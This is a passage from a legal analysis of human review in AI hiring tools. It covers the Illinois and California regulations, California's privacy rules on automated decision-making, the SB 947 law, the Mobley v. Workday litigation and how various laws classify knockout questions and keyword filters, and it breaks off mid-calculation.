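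People can also enforce the Illinois law themselves by filing an administrative charge or a civil complaint in state court, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*. Applicants have no such right to sue under New York City's Local Law 144 or Colorado's disclosure and review rules. There seem to be no published rulings or penalties under Illinois's AI provisions yet, but the provisions are less than a year old, and the state allows two years to file a discrimination charge.

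### California's civil rights regulations

California's regulations also apply whether or not a human makes the final decision. The state's Civil Rights Council issued them under California's employment discrimination law, and they took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover computational processes that make an employment decision or facilitate a human's decision, including software that screens résumés, analyses recorded interviews or targets job advertisements. A score that counts for 33% of a hiring decision facilitates it, even if an interview counts for 34%.

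An employer that uses such a system must not discriminate against applicants or employees. In a lawsuit, a court can consider whether the employer tested the system for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. The regulations do not require these tests, but an employer that never ran any has less evidence to use in its defence.

California employers must keep data from automated systems for at least four years, a year longer than Colorado requires. In the hypothetical vacancy, the employer would have to keep scores for both the 650 applicants it rejected in bulk and the 50 whose files the recruiter opened. An applicant who sued could ask for these scores and use them to compare how the software treated different groups.

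The regulations also address when a vendor acts as an employer's agent. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reports that a federal court has allowed discrimination claims to proceed against the vendor Workday over its screening tools.

Regulators seem to be taking more interest in these tools. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described increasingly complex rules for employers that screen candidates with AI. But neither the civil rights regulations nor the Illinois ban gives a rejected applicant the right to have a person read the application.

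### What the privacy agency means by human involvement

A separate regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, wrote the state's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, but employers already using ADMT have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT provisions. The regulations apply to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data use. Government bodies and many non-profits are exempt.

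ADMT is technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For the involvement to count, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
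- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A recruiter who sees a score of 38 must therefore know what the number measures and how to use it. The law firm Ogletree interprets this as requiring employers to train their reviewers. Unlike Colorado's definition of human review, this definition does not expressly require a reviewer to know which factors produced the score.

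Reviewing other relevant information will usually mean reading the résumé and the applicant's answers. The bulk rejection of the 650 applicants fails this requirement because the recruiter looked only at their ranking. But the definition sets no minimum reading time and, unlike Colorado's, does not expressly bar the reviewer from defaulting to the software's output. A recruiter with strong automation bias might therefore satisfy the definition by reading each file and then following the score.

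A recruiter who needs a manager's permission to advance anyone below the software's cut-off lacks the authority to change the decision based on their own analysis, even if the software has a button that reverses a rejection. The manager has that authority, but would also have to review the application.

If a reviewer meets all three requirements, the technology is not ADMT for that decision and the employer has no ADMT duties. Ogletree calls this the "human involvement" exception. It is part of the definition, so an employer does not have to apply for it or register its use. An applicant who never receives a notice therefore cannot tell whether a recruiter properly reviewed the application or the employer wrongly decided that the rules did not apply.

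The same software can be ADMT for some applicants and not for others. In the invented vacancy, the recruiter might have been involved enough for the 50 files they read, but not for the 650 they didn't open. The employer must give notice before using ADMT and can't know in advance who will rank below 50th, so it would have to notify everyone the software would score.

Databases and spreadsheets are exempt only if they do not replace human decision-making, which makes it harder to use a searchable résumé database as a loophole. If a recruiter searches for a particular skill and rejects everyone the search does not return, the database has arguably replaced a human decision about those people.

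### Notice, opt-out and the two exceptions

The duties apply when a business uses ADMT for a significant decision, which includes hiring someone or offering them work as an independent contractor. California's rules can therefore protect a self-employed courier whom Colorado's law would probably not cover.

The employer must explain what the software is for and how it works before using it, and must assess the risks to applicants' privacy. Applicants can later ask how the software was used in their case. According to the National Law Review, the employer must then tell them the outcome and how it used the software's output to reach it. If the employer plans to use the same output for another significant decision about the applicant, it must explain that too.

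In principle, applicants can also opt out of ADMT. The employer must then decide without it, which in practice means involving a person. But two exceptions in the rules will probably leave few applicants with this right.

Under the human-appeal exception, an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and consider anything the applicant submits. The employer must also explain how to appeal and make the process easy. It generally has 45 days to respond and can extend this to 90, so it may fill the vacancy before it responds.

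The hiring exception is more useful to employers because it does not require them to offer an appeal. It applies if the employer uses the ADMT only to assess how well an applicant could do the job, and if the ADMT works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. The model in the hypothetical vacancy might qualify if it scored only job-related skills and experience.

A model that also predicts whether an applicant will soon leave for another employer should not qualify for the exception. The regulations define performance at work as carrying out the duties of the job, and expressly exclude interest in other employment opportunities, union membership and interest in unionising. An employer that uses a vendor's single score combining ability with likely loyalty could therefore lose the exception.

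| How the employer decides | Main ADMT duties | Human review for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer meets all three requirements | None | Before the decision |
| Software decides, hiring exception applies | Notice, explanation on request, risk assessment | None |
| Software decides, employer offers an appeal | Notice, explanation on request, risk assessment | After rejection, on request |
| Software decides, no exception applies | Notice, explanation on request, risk assessment, opt-out | If the applicant opts out |

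The hiring exception would let the employer reject the 650 lower-ranked applicants without reading their files or hearing any appeals. Using the exception would probably cost less than real human involvement, even with the remaining ADMT duties. Claiming human involvement after only a nominal review might cost even less, and although it would break the rules, it might be hard to detect.

### How the definition narrowed

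The first formal draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (November 2024), would have covered many decisions in which a person took a real part. It defined ADMT to include technology that "substantially" facilitated human decision-making, meaning that its output was a key factor in the decision. The draft gave the example of a score that a human reviewer used as a primary factor. It would therefore have covered an employer whose recruiters read every file but relied mainly on the scores.

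In May 2025, after what the law firm Faegre Drinker calls broad criticism (*CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*), the agency replaced this test with the present definition. According to Freshfields, the new definition covers technology that replaces human decision-making, but not technology that "just" facilitates it. The Civil Rights Council's regulations cover both kinds of technology.

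| | November 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Score is a key factor, but a person properly reviews each file | Covered | Not covered |
| Software decides and nobody properly reviews the file | Covered | Covered |
| Risk assessment addresses the need for human involvement | Required | Not required |

The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed the draft's requirement that businesses evaluate the need for human involvement when they assess risks, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The agency accepted comments on the revised text until 2 June 2025, made no further substantive changes, and adopted the rules on 24 July.

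The hiring exception also became easier to use. According to California Privacy Protection Agency slides, an earlier version would have required an employer to evaluate the technology, to ensure that it worked as intended and did not discriminate, and to put safeguards in place. Under the final exception, the technology must meet a similar standard, but the employer does not have to test it first. An employer that has run no tests can rely on the exception until somebody shows that the software discriminates.

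The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) objected to the wider definition on legal grounds, arguing that the agency was turning a limited privacy law into broad AI regulation and creating opt-out rights that the statute did not contain. It wanted the opt-out to cover only significant decisions made without human involvement, which is close to what the agency adopted.

Some businesses thought even the revised definition was too broad. One commenter objected that it could cover matters such as eligibility for routine bonuses, and that voters had not intended this when they approved Proposition 24, the ballot measure that expanded the privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency defended the revised text, saying it focused on higher-risk uses of technology without human involvement.

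There is a reasonable argument for exempting employers whose recruiters read every application carefully. Their applicants have already had the human review that other employers may offer only on appeal, so a notice about the software would add less protection. A broad definition could also require the same paperwork from these employers as from those that let software reject everyone below a cut-off.

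The argument for the earlier draft is that hiring software usually influences recruiters' decisions without replacing them, as Data & Society pointed out in New York. Under the draft, applicants would have learned about the software and could have asked how it affected the result. Under the final definition, human review counts as sufficient protection, even though employers don't have to check whether recruiters ever disagree with the scores.

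### A new California law for workers but not applicants

In 2025, California legislators passed Senate Bill 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, but it did not become law. The bill would have required employers to give employees and applicants written notice that they used AI for employment decisions, according to Ogletree. Applicants would have been entitled to this notice regardless of a recruiter's role. The bill would also have prohibited employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers.

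Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He shared the concern about unregulated automated decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. His objection resembles the one businesses made to the privacy agency's first draft, since both concern software that only assists a person.

A narrower bill, Senate Bill 947, succeeded a year later. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The state's federation of labour unions sponsored the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) by the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions.

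The law prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the output. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the employer must then notify the worker when it announces the decision and, if asked, describe the data it used.

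To corroborate the software's output, the reviewer must do more than approve it. They might check personnel files, samples of the employee's work or witness interviews, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the worker. This is a useful safeguard against automation bias because a reviewer who is unsure may not simply accept the software's answer.

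Advisers disagree about what evidence the reviewer must use. Employment Practices Solutions thinks the reviewer must use information from outside the system, whereas CDF Labor Law says the data behind the output could be enough. Reviewers would be more likely to catch errors in those data under the stricter reading. If software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because a faulty scanner missed half their parcels, a reviewer who checks only the scanner's records may confirm the mistake.

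From July 2027, California's Senate Bill 947 will require employers that rely primarily on software to dismiss someone to have a person corroborate the reasons. The bill does not cover hiring, so employers can still let software reject job applicants. As under the EU's Platform Work Directive, people who already have work are entitled to more human involvement than applicants.

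## Mobley v. Workday and the defence that a human decides

Federal laws against job discrimination apply whether a person or software makes the final decision, as do the civil rights rules in Illinois and California. A company can still argue that its software caused no rejections because people made the decisions themselves. *Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of that argument. Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 over the screening tools in its hiring system, but did not sue any of the employers that turned him down. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco has since ruled on which claims may proceed. As of December 2026, no judge or jury has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

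### Mobley's applications and rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to the allegations in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday, and every application failed. His résumé listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He argues that software could infer his race and age from such details. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he says he was already doing equivalent work as a contractor.

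Mobley applied to another company, Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Given the timing and the number of rejections, Judge Lin considered it plausible that software had rejected him automatically. At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

A rejection within 55 minutes in the middle of the night suggests that nobody read the application, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible. Workday noted in a 2025 brief that a knockout question, such as one about willingness to relocate, can trigger an immediate rejection without AI. It also pointed out that four applicants who had joined the case complained of emails outside business hours but didn't give anyone's time zone. At 1:50 a.m. in New York, it is around midday in India, where a recruiter could be at work.

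Workday also questioned Mobley and the other four under oath. Mobley could document or recall only 20 of the jobs he said he had applied for through its system. The other four all admitted applying for at least some jobs whose requirements they didn't meet, and Target had hired one of them through Workday. These answers make a long run of rejections weaker evidence of discrimination, though they don't show that the software is fair.

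### The vendor as the employer's agent

Judge Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 and allowed Mobley to rewrite it. She found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory", as quoted in Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley that April.

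In July 2024 Judge Lin let the main claims proceed. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to advance are such functions, whether the agent uses people or software.

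Ordinary software vendors are not agents under this ruling. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. The employer would be responsible for such a rule, as in the EEOC's iTutorGroup settlement. According to Mobley, Workday's tools differ because they use AI to recommend some candidates and reject others.

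At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Judge Lin that nobody would be liable without the agent theory. In SCHUFA, the CJEU was concerned about a similar gap.

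Mobley lost on other points. Judge Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since Mobley had alleged at most that Workday knew of its tools' effects. The surviving claims were for disparate impact, which does not require intent.

Workday could still argue after the agent ruling that people make the hiring decisions. The court held that a vendor is an agent if employers delegate screening to it, and Mobley still has to prove that they did.

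### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. People with similar claims must opt in to a collective action, whereas the usual class action for damages includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard Mobley had to meet a "low bar".

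Workday argued that nobody could belong to the collective because its software does not recommend candidates. In response, the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) cites Workday's descriptions of its software. The company's website advertised AI-driven job recommendations, and its Candidate Skills Match feature rates how well an applicant's skills fit a vacancy as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin thought a "low" rating could amount to denying a recommendation, even if only the employer could reject the applicant.

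To belong to the collective, an applicant must meet three conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application
- the result was not a recommendation to hire
- the employer received that result, or Workday rejected the applicant automatically

This definition does not depend on how much weight the recruiter gave the score. Judge Lin reasoned that the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Applicants can therefore seek an order stopping the practice without proving that they would otherwise have got the job, although they may need stronger proof to claim damages.

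Few applicants can tell whether an employer had turned on an AI feature, so the plaintiffs needed Workday's records. In July 2025 Judge Lin extended the collective to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* She ordered Workday to identify the customers using its AI features. After Workday objected to naming them, she set a deadline for it to give an administrator a list of employers, HR Dive reported.

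### The 2026 rulings on age, California and disability

Federal age discrimination law does not clearly allow job applicants to claim disparate impact. The relevant provision prohibits practices that deprive "any individual" of opportunities or otherwise harm their "status as an employee". Workday argued that this wording excludes applicants, and that Congress had tried and failed to add them. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had already ruled that applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the provision.

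Judge Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026. According to HR Dive, she followed a 2017 decision of her own court and was also persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the law covers applicants. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the ruling changed little, because applicants had brought such claims for years. But the collective could not continue on its present theory without it. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Judge Lin's, could still overturn the ruling, but in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

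The March ruling also dismissed claims under California law because the complaint did not connect the applicants' rejections to the state. It dismissed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, as well. Bussing doubted that screening tools could detect cancer or asthma from a job application. The plaintiffs then alleged that software could infer poor health from medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery.

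On 22 June Judge Lin allowed both sets of claims to proceed. The California claims could cover applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. HR Dive noted that Workday did not dispute this account of its operations.

Workday argued that its liability under California law depended on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Lin rejected this, holding that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. Applicants can therefore sue the vendor under California law without first proving a case against each employer, but they still have to prove that its tools discriminated.

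### Workday's argument that its customers decide

Workday describes its recruiting software as a product that customers operate, like a word processor. Customers choose which features to switch on, can ignore the AI's output and can review each application. They also write the rejection emails and make the hiring decisions. In March 2026 the company told HR Dive that its products have "a focus on human decision-making" and that it does not train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability.

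Employers that can review every application may not do so. Workday explained in its own brief that some customers sort applicants into groups and send mass rejections. Even if age is left out of the training data, a model can still favour younger people by using graduation years or length of experience.

| Date | Workday's argument | Judge Lin's response |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A software vendor is not covered by these laws | Dismissed the complaint, with permission to rewrite it |
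| July 2024 | Same argument against the new complaint | A vendor is covered if employers delegated screening to it |
| May 2025 | Customers control the features, and Workday recommends nobody | Enough similarity to notify applicants; evidence to come later |
| June 2026 | An agent's liability depends on its customers' | Rejected under California law |
| November 2026 | Customers made every decision, so agency must be judged job by job | Hearing on 9 March 2027 |

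She has thus rejected the argument as a reason to end the case early, but has not yet weighed the evidence for it.

The plaintiffs asked for class certification in September 2026, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the proposed classes allege race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday said there was no evidence its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of them.

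If Workday wins by showing that its customers made the hiring decisions, those customers would become the obvious targets of future lawsuits, and plaintiffs could use Workday's account as evidence that the customers were responsible.

### Teal and the challenge to a single step

An employer might argue that later human decisions corrected any unfairness in the software's ranking. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required candidates for promotion to pass a written test, which 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The final result favoured Black candidates, because the state promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white ones. By five votes to four, the Court held that Black candidates who failed could still challenge the test. The Civil Rights Act protects each individual's opportunity to compete,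 and promoting other Black candidates did not restore that opportunity to those the test had excluded.

Suppose the invented employer fills ten similar vacancies, and its software scores 4,000 men and 3,000 women. The recruiter opens the files of 320 men and 180 women, and the employer hires five of each. Women are then more likely to be hired than men (1 in 600 compared with 1 in 800). Under *Teal*, the 2,820 women whose files the recruiter never opened could still challenge the ranking.

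*Teal* applies most easily to software that rejects everyone below a cut-off, which works like the written test in that case. It should also apply where a recruiter opens only the top 50 files, because the other applicants are never considered. The comparison is weaker if the recruiter reads every file with the score beside it. A low score then excludes nobody by itself, and an applicant would have to show how much it influenced the recruiter.

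*Teal* does not make every hiring step with unequal results unlawful, since an employer can defend a test that is properly related to the job. In an age case, the employer has a broader defence if it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. *Teal* concerned race under the Civil Rights Act, which expressly protects applicants. Extending it to older applicants depends on Judge Lin's March 2026 ruling, or others like it, surviving on appeal.

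### Staub and the biased recommendation

*Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) concerned a decision-maker who relied on other people's biased reports. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had violated it. The hospital's head of human resources reviewed his file and dismissed him. Staub did not accuse her of hostility to the military.

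The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of bias, intending to cause a dismissal or similar harm, and the act is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of that harm. An independent investigation by the person who decides does not automatically protect the employer, but it does if it leads to the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's act. Lawyers call this theory of liability the "cat's paw" theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts from a fire.

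*Staub* could apply directly if a biased manager used software to exclude people. For example, a manager who wants younger staff might tell the system to mark down anyone with more than 15 years' experience, and a recruiter unaware of this might then reject the lowest-scoring applicants. The manager intended the result and the recruiter carried it out, so the recruiter's innocence should not protect the employer.

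*Staub* is harder to apply to a model that learned a bias from past hiring data, because it requires someone who intended the harm and a model has no motive. The Court also did not decide whether an employer is liable for an outside vendor's bias. Applicants harmed by such a model need to rely on disparate impact, which is Mobley's remaining theory.

*Staub* is still a useful guide to when human review should count. A recruiter who reads the résumé and rejects the applicant for lacking a required licence has a reason unrelated to the score. But if the recruiter reads only an AI summary that leaves out relevant experience, the recruiter's reason depends on the AI's error. An employer would therefore need to know what its recruiters read, as well as whether they approved each rejection.

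### Proving causation across thousands of employers

Even if Workday's tools rated older people lower on average, the plaintiffs would have to show that the ratings affected who advanced. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had handed over contained no ages. It also says the expert would not give an opinion on causation. Judge Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age, but some applicants leave them out to avoid age discrimination.

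Workday also compared what the applicants reported about 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature with what they reported about nearly 500 that had not. Applicants described rejection or silence from both groups. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because when 1,000 people apply for one job, at least 999 will not get it, whatever method the employer uses. The useful comparison would be between the success rates of older and younger applicants with the feature on and off.

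Differences between employers make the effect harder to measure. Suppose the software rates 30% of younger applicants "strong" but only 20% of older ones. One employer interviews everyone rated "strong" and nobody else. Another ignores the ratings and interviews 25% of each group. The first employer interviews older applicants at 0.67 times the rate of younger ones, while the second interviews both groups at the same rate. If both employers receive the same number of applications from each group, the combined ratio is 22.5% ÷ 27.5%, or about 0.82. This figure understates the harm at the first employer and suggests harm at the second, where there was none.

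In her 2025 order, Judge Lin accepted that the effect might vary, since most large disparate-impact cases include units with little or no disparity. She treated Workday's AI system as a common policy with an overall effect that statistics could show, but said Workday could later present evidence that the system does not work uniformly. Workday now says that two companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them separately.

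In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart for discrimination as a class, largely because local managers had made the decisions about pay and promotion. The Court said that a biased test given to every applicant, by contrast, could justify a class action. The dispute over certification in *Mobley* is therefore partly about whether Workday's AI resembles a shared test or merely informs decisions made by thousands of separate managers.

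The argument that a human decides may help Workday most in opposing certification. If the plaintiffs lost certification, that would not prove that the software was fair, and individuals could still sue. But few rejected applicants could afford on their own the experts and records needed to test a ranking model.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The EEOC has changed its position on disparate impact since it supported Mobley. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority, and the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website, as Bloomberg Government reported. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion went further by calling the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional.

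Mobley's lawyers can continue without the government's support, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the age discrimination law in 2005. The Justice Department's objection about race also has less force against an age claim, because the Constitution restricts government distinctions by age much less than those by race.

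The EEOC's retreat matters more to applicants who have not found a lawyer. The EEOC can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint, but an applicant usually has to sue and survive a motion to dismiss before getting them. A change in the EEOC's interpretation could also remove one of the reasons for Judge Lin's ruling that the age law protects applicants, although the 2017 decision she followed did not depend on the agency's view.

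### The Eightfold suit and the report behind the decision

In a 2026 lawsuit against Eightfold AI, another hiring software company, applicants allege that Eightfold compiled reports on them without their knowledge or consent, using unverified information from third parties, and ranked them by their "likelihood of success". The lawsuit does not depend on disparate impact. HR Dive described the case as ongoing in March 2026.

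The applicants rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that also covers background checks for jobs. It applies to a "consumer report", which can include information about someone's character or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies for use in hiring. Before getting such a report, an employer must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant "based in whole or in part" on the report, the employer must give the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights. If the applicant disputes something in the report as mistaken, the agency must generally investigate within 30 days.

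If a software score counts as a consumer report, these duties apply even when a recruiter makes the decision. Suppose a recruiter carefully reads an application, considers a score of 38 and rejects the candidate partly because of it. The review might be meaningful enough to take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR or California's privacy rules, but the employer would still have relied on the report "in part". The applicant also would not have to show that the score disadvantaged a protected group.

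It is harder to determine whether the vendor is a reporting agency. The law covers businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold's alleged use of outside sources makes it resemble a background-check company, or SCHUFA. A vendor that only compares a résumé with the employer's job description could argue more convincingly that it is just running the employer's software. In the invented vacancy, the model used only the applicants' résumés, so the 650 people rejected in bulk would have a weaker claim than people a vendor had researched online.

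Even a successful claim under this law would not require anyone to reconsider an accurate score. An applicant might learn that the file wrongly recorded a two-year gap in employment and have it corrected. But if the file was accurate and the model ranked the applicant 400th, the employer could send the required notices and reject the application without reading it.

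## Knockout questions and keyword filters

Workday argued in *Mobley* that a knockout question can cause an immediate rejection without AI. Applying such a fixed rule requires neither a model nor a person, so it is the most automated step in many hiring processes. It can also be the least regulated, because several laws on automated hiring define the technology they cover by how it works, and a rule written by a recruiter may not fit the definition.

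### A licence question and a keyword search

Suppose an employer is hiring a forklift driver, and its application form asks, "Do you hold a current forklift licence?" If the answer is "no", the software moves the application to the rejected stage and schedules an email, regardless of the rest of the application. Someone who clicked the wrong box, or whose licence arrives next week, gets the same result as someone who has never driven a forklift.

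A Boolean keyword search combines words with AND, OR and NOT, and each résumé either satisfies the search or fails it. For the same job, a recruiter might type:

(forklift OR "lift truck") AND (licence OR certificate) AND NOT trainee

Suppose the software matches exact words and the employer has set it to reject every résumé that fails the search.

| Wording in the résumé | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
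| Certified lift truck operator since 2015 | Rejected | "Certified" is neither "licence" nor "certificate" |
| Forklift driver with licence, supervised one trainee | Rejected | Contains "trainee" |
| No forklift licence yet | Advances | Contains "forklift" and "licence" |

The search rejects two apparently qualified drivers and advances the one applicant without a licence. A recruiter who read the three résumés would notice the mistake immediately. Many employers use such a search only to choose which résumés to open. The search itself then rejects nobody, though a recruiter may later reject the applicants with unopened résumés in bulk.

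### Definitions that require inference

The EU's AI Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The licence question fits this exclusion well, because a person wrote the rule and the software only carries it out.

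It is less clear whether the keyword search counts as AI, because recital 12 also treats "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI, and these can rely on rules that people wrote. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) do not fully resolve the conflict. They exclude database software that filters records by specific criteria, such as a search for everyone who bought a certain product last month. But they include expert systems, which apply knowledge that human experts have encoded, and they list searching and matching among the operations such systems use.

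Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the examples and argued that the guidelines had magnified the recital's contradictions. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties made a similar complaint in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). Still, a Boolean search is much closer to the customer search than to an expert system. A medical expert system combines many encoded facts to reach a conclusion about a patient that nobody specified in advance, whereas a recruiter running a Boolean search specifies exactly which words a résumé must contain. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically.

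New York City's test depends on whether a computer helped choose the criteria. The final rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection counts a technique as machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI only if it generates a prediction or classification and a computer "at least in part" identifies the inputs and their relative importance to improve accuracy. In both forklift examples, a person chose every input. Confusingly, the rule also gives "categorizing a candidate's resume based on key words" as an example of the output it regulates. But that output must come from a technique that meets the definition, so the example probably refers to software that helped choose the keywords.

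The Illinois Human Rights Act defines AI in almost the same words as the EU, but omits the references to autonomy and adaptiveness. It also has no equivalent of recital 12, which excludes rules that people wrote, so applicants have a better argument in Illinois that knockout questions count as AI. The European Commission's guidelines cite a technical standard that defines inference as reasoning from known premises, which can be rules or facts, to conclusions. Under that definition, software makes an inference when it applies the rule "reject anyone without a licence" to an applicant who answered that they have none. The employer's best reply is that the statute requires a system to infer *how* to generate its output, and a person had already specified that for this system. The employer would probably win, but the question is unsettled.

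### Definitions that do not require inference

Colorado's definition of ADMT requires only that the technology "uses computation" to generate output for a decision about someone. Comparing an answer with the word "no" is computation, and sorting applicants into pass and fail is a classification. The Colorado General Assembly exempted narrow procedural tasks, but apparently only if they do not generate a prediction or inference about a person and do not materially influence the decision. The licence rule makes no prediction, but it determines the result, so the exemption should not apply.

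The keyword search is harder to classify because Colorado unconditionally exempts databases. An employer could argue the search is just a function of its applicant database. The attorney general could reply that storing résumés is different from rejecting them. The exemption for spreadsheets is narrower because it requires human analysis. If a formula writes "reject" beside each applicant without a licence and a recruiter deletes those rows, the formula has arguably done the analysis.

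By contrast, the New York City (2021) statute lists spreadsheets and databases as examples of tools that neither support discretionary decisions nor materially affect people, so an employer there cannot exempt a model just by running it in a spreadsheet. California's privacy rules have a similar condition. Their technical test for ADMT requires only computation, so both forklift rules count as ADMT if nobody properly reviews the rejections. California's civil rights regulations go further and list screening résumés for particular terms or patterns as an example of what they cover.

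Article 22 of the GDPR concerns "automated processing" with any technology. This includes profiling but is not limited to it, so the article can apply even to a yes-or-no question that barely evaluates the applicant. If no person takes part in the rejection, the employer needs one of the article's exceptions. It has a fairly good argument that the decision is necessary for the contract if it is enforcing a genuine licence requirement, but not if it is using the badly written keyword search. UK law has similar wording, but the ICO does not regard enforcing a yes-or-no question as a decision.

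The table applies only the technical part of each definition and assumes that software rejects the applicant without human review. In the last column, the software learned each keyword's point value from data on past hires.

| Law | Licence question | Boolean search | Learned keyword score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excluded | Probably excluded | Probably covered |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Excluded | Excluded if a person chose the words | Covered |
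| Illinois Human Rights Act | Unclear, probably excluded | Unclear, probably excluded | Covered |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| California privacy rules | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| California civil rights rules | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| GDPR (EU) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| UK GDPR | Excluded, according to the ICO | Unclear | Covered |

A tool that meets the technical definition may still fall outside a law for another reason, such as how much weight the employer gives its output.

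### Stacked questions and weighted keywords

Employers often ask several knockout questions in a row. The lawyer James Sherer told Fleischer-Black that New York City might require an audit if an employer combined enough of them and the algorithm was sophisticated enough, but that the threshold was unclear. The number of questions affects how much the software determines the outcome, but it should not affect whether the software meets the technical definition, because a person still wrote each rule.

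In the EU, the structure of the rules could matter more than their number. For example, software might accept applicants without a licence if they have five years' experience and a safety certificate, unless the job is on a night shift. As an employer adds more conditions that depend on one another, its rules begin to resemble an expert system, but the Commission does not specify when they would become one.

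Stacking can also produce a disparity that no single question reveals. Suppose that 90% of men and 85% of women pass each of five questions, and that passing one does not affect the chance of passing another. On each question, women pass at 0.94 times the men's rate, well above the four-fifths benchmark. For all five together, the ratio is:

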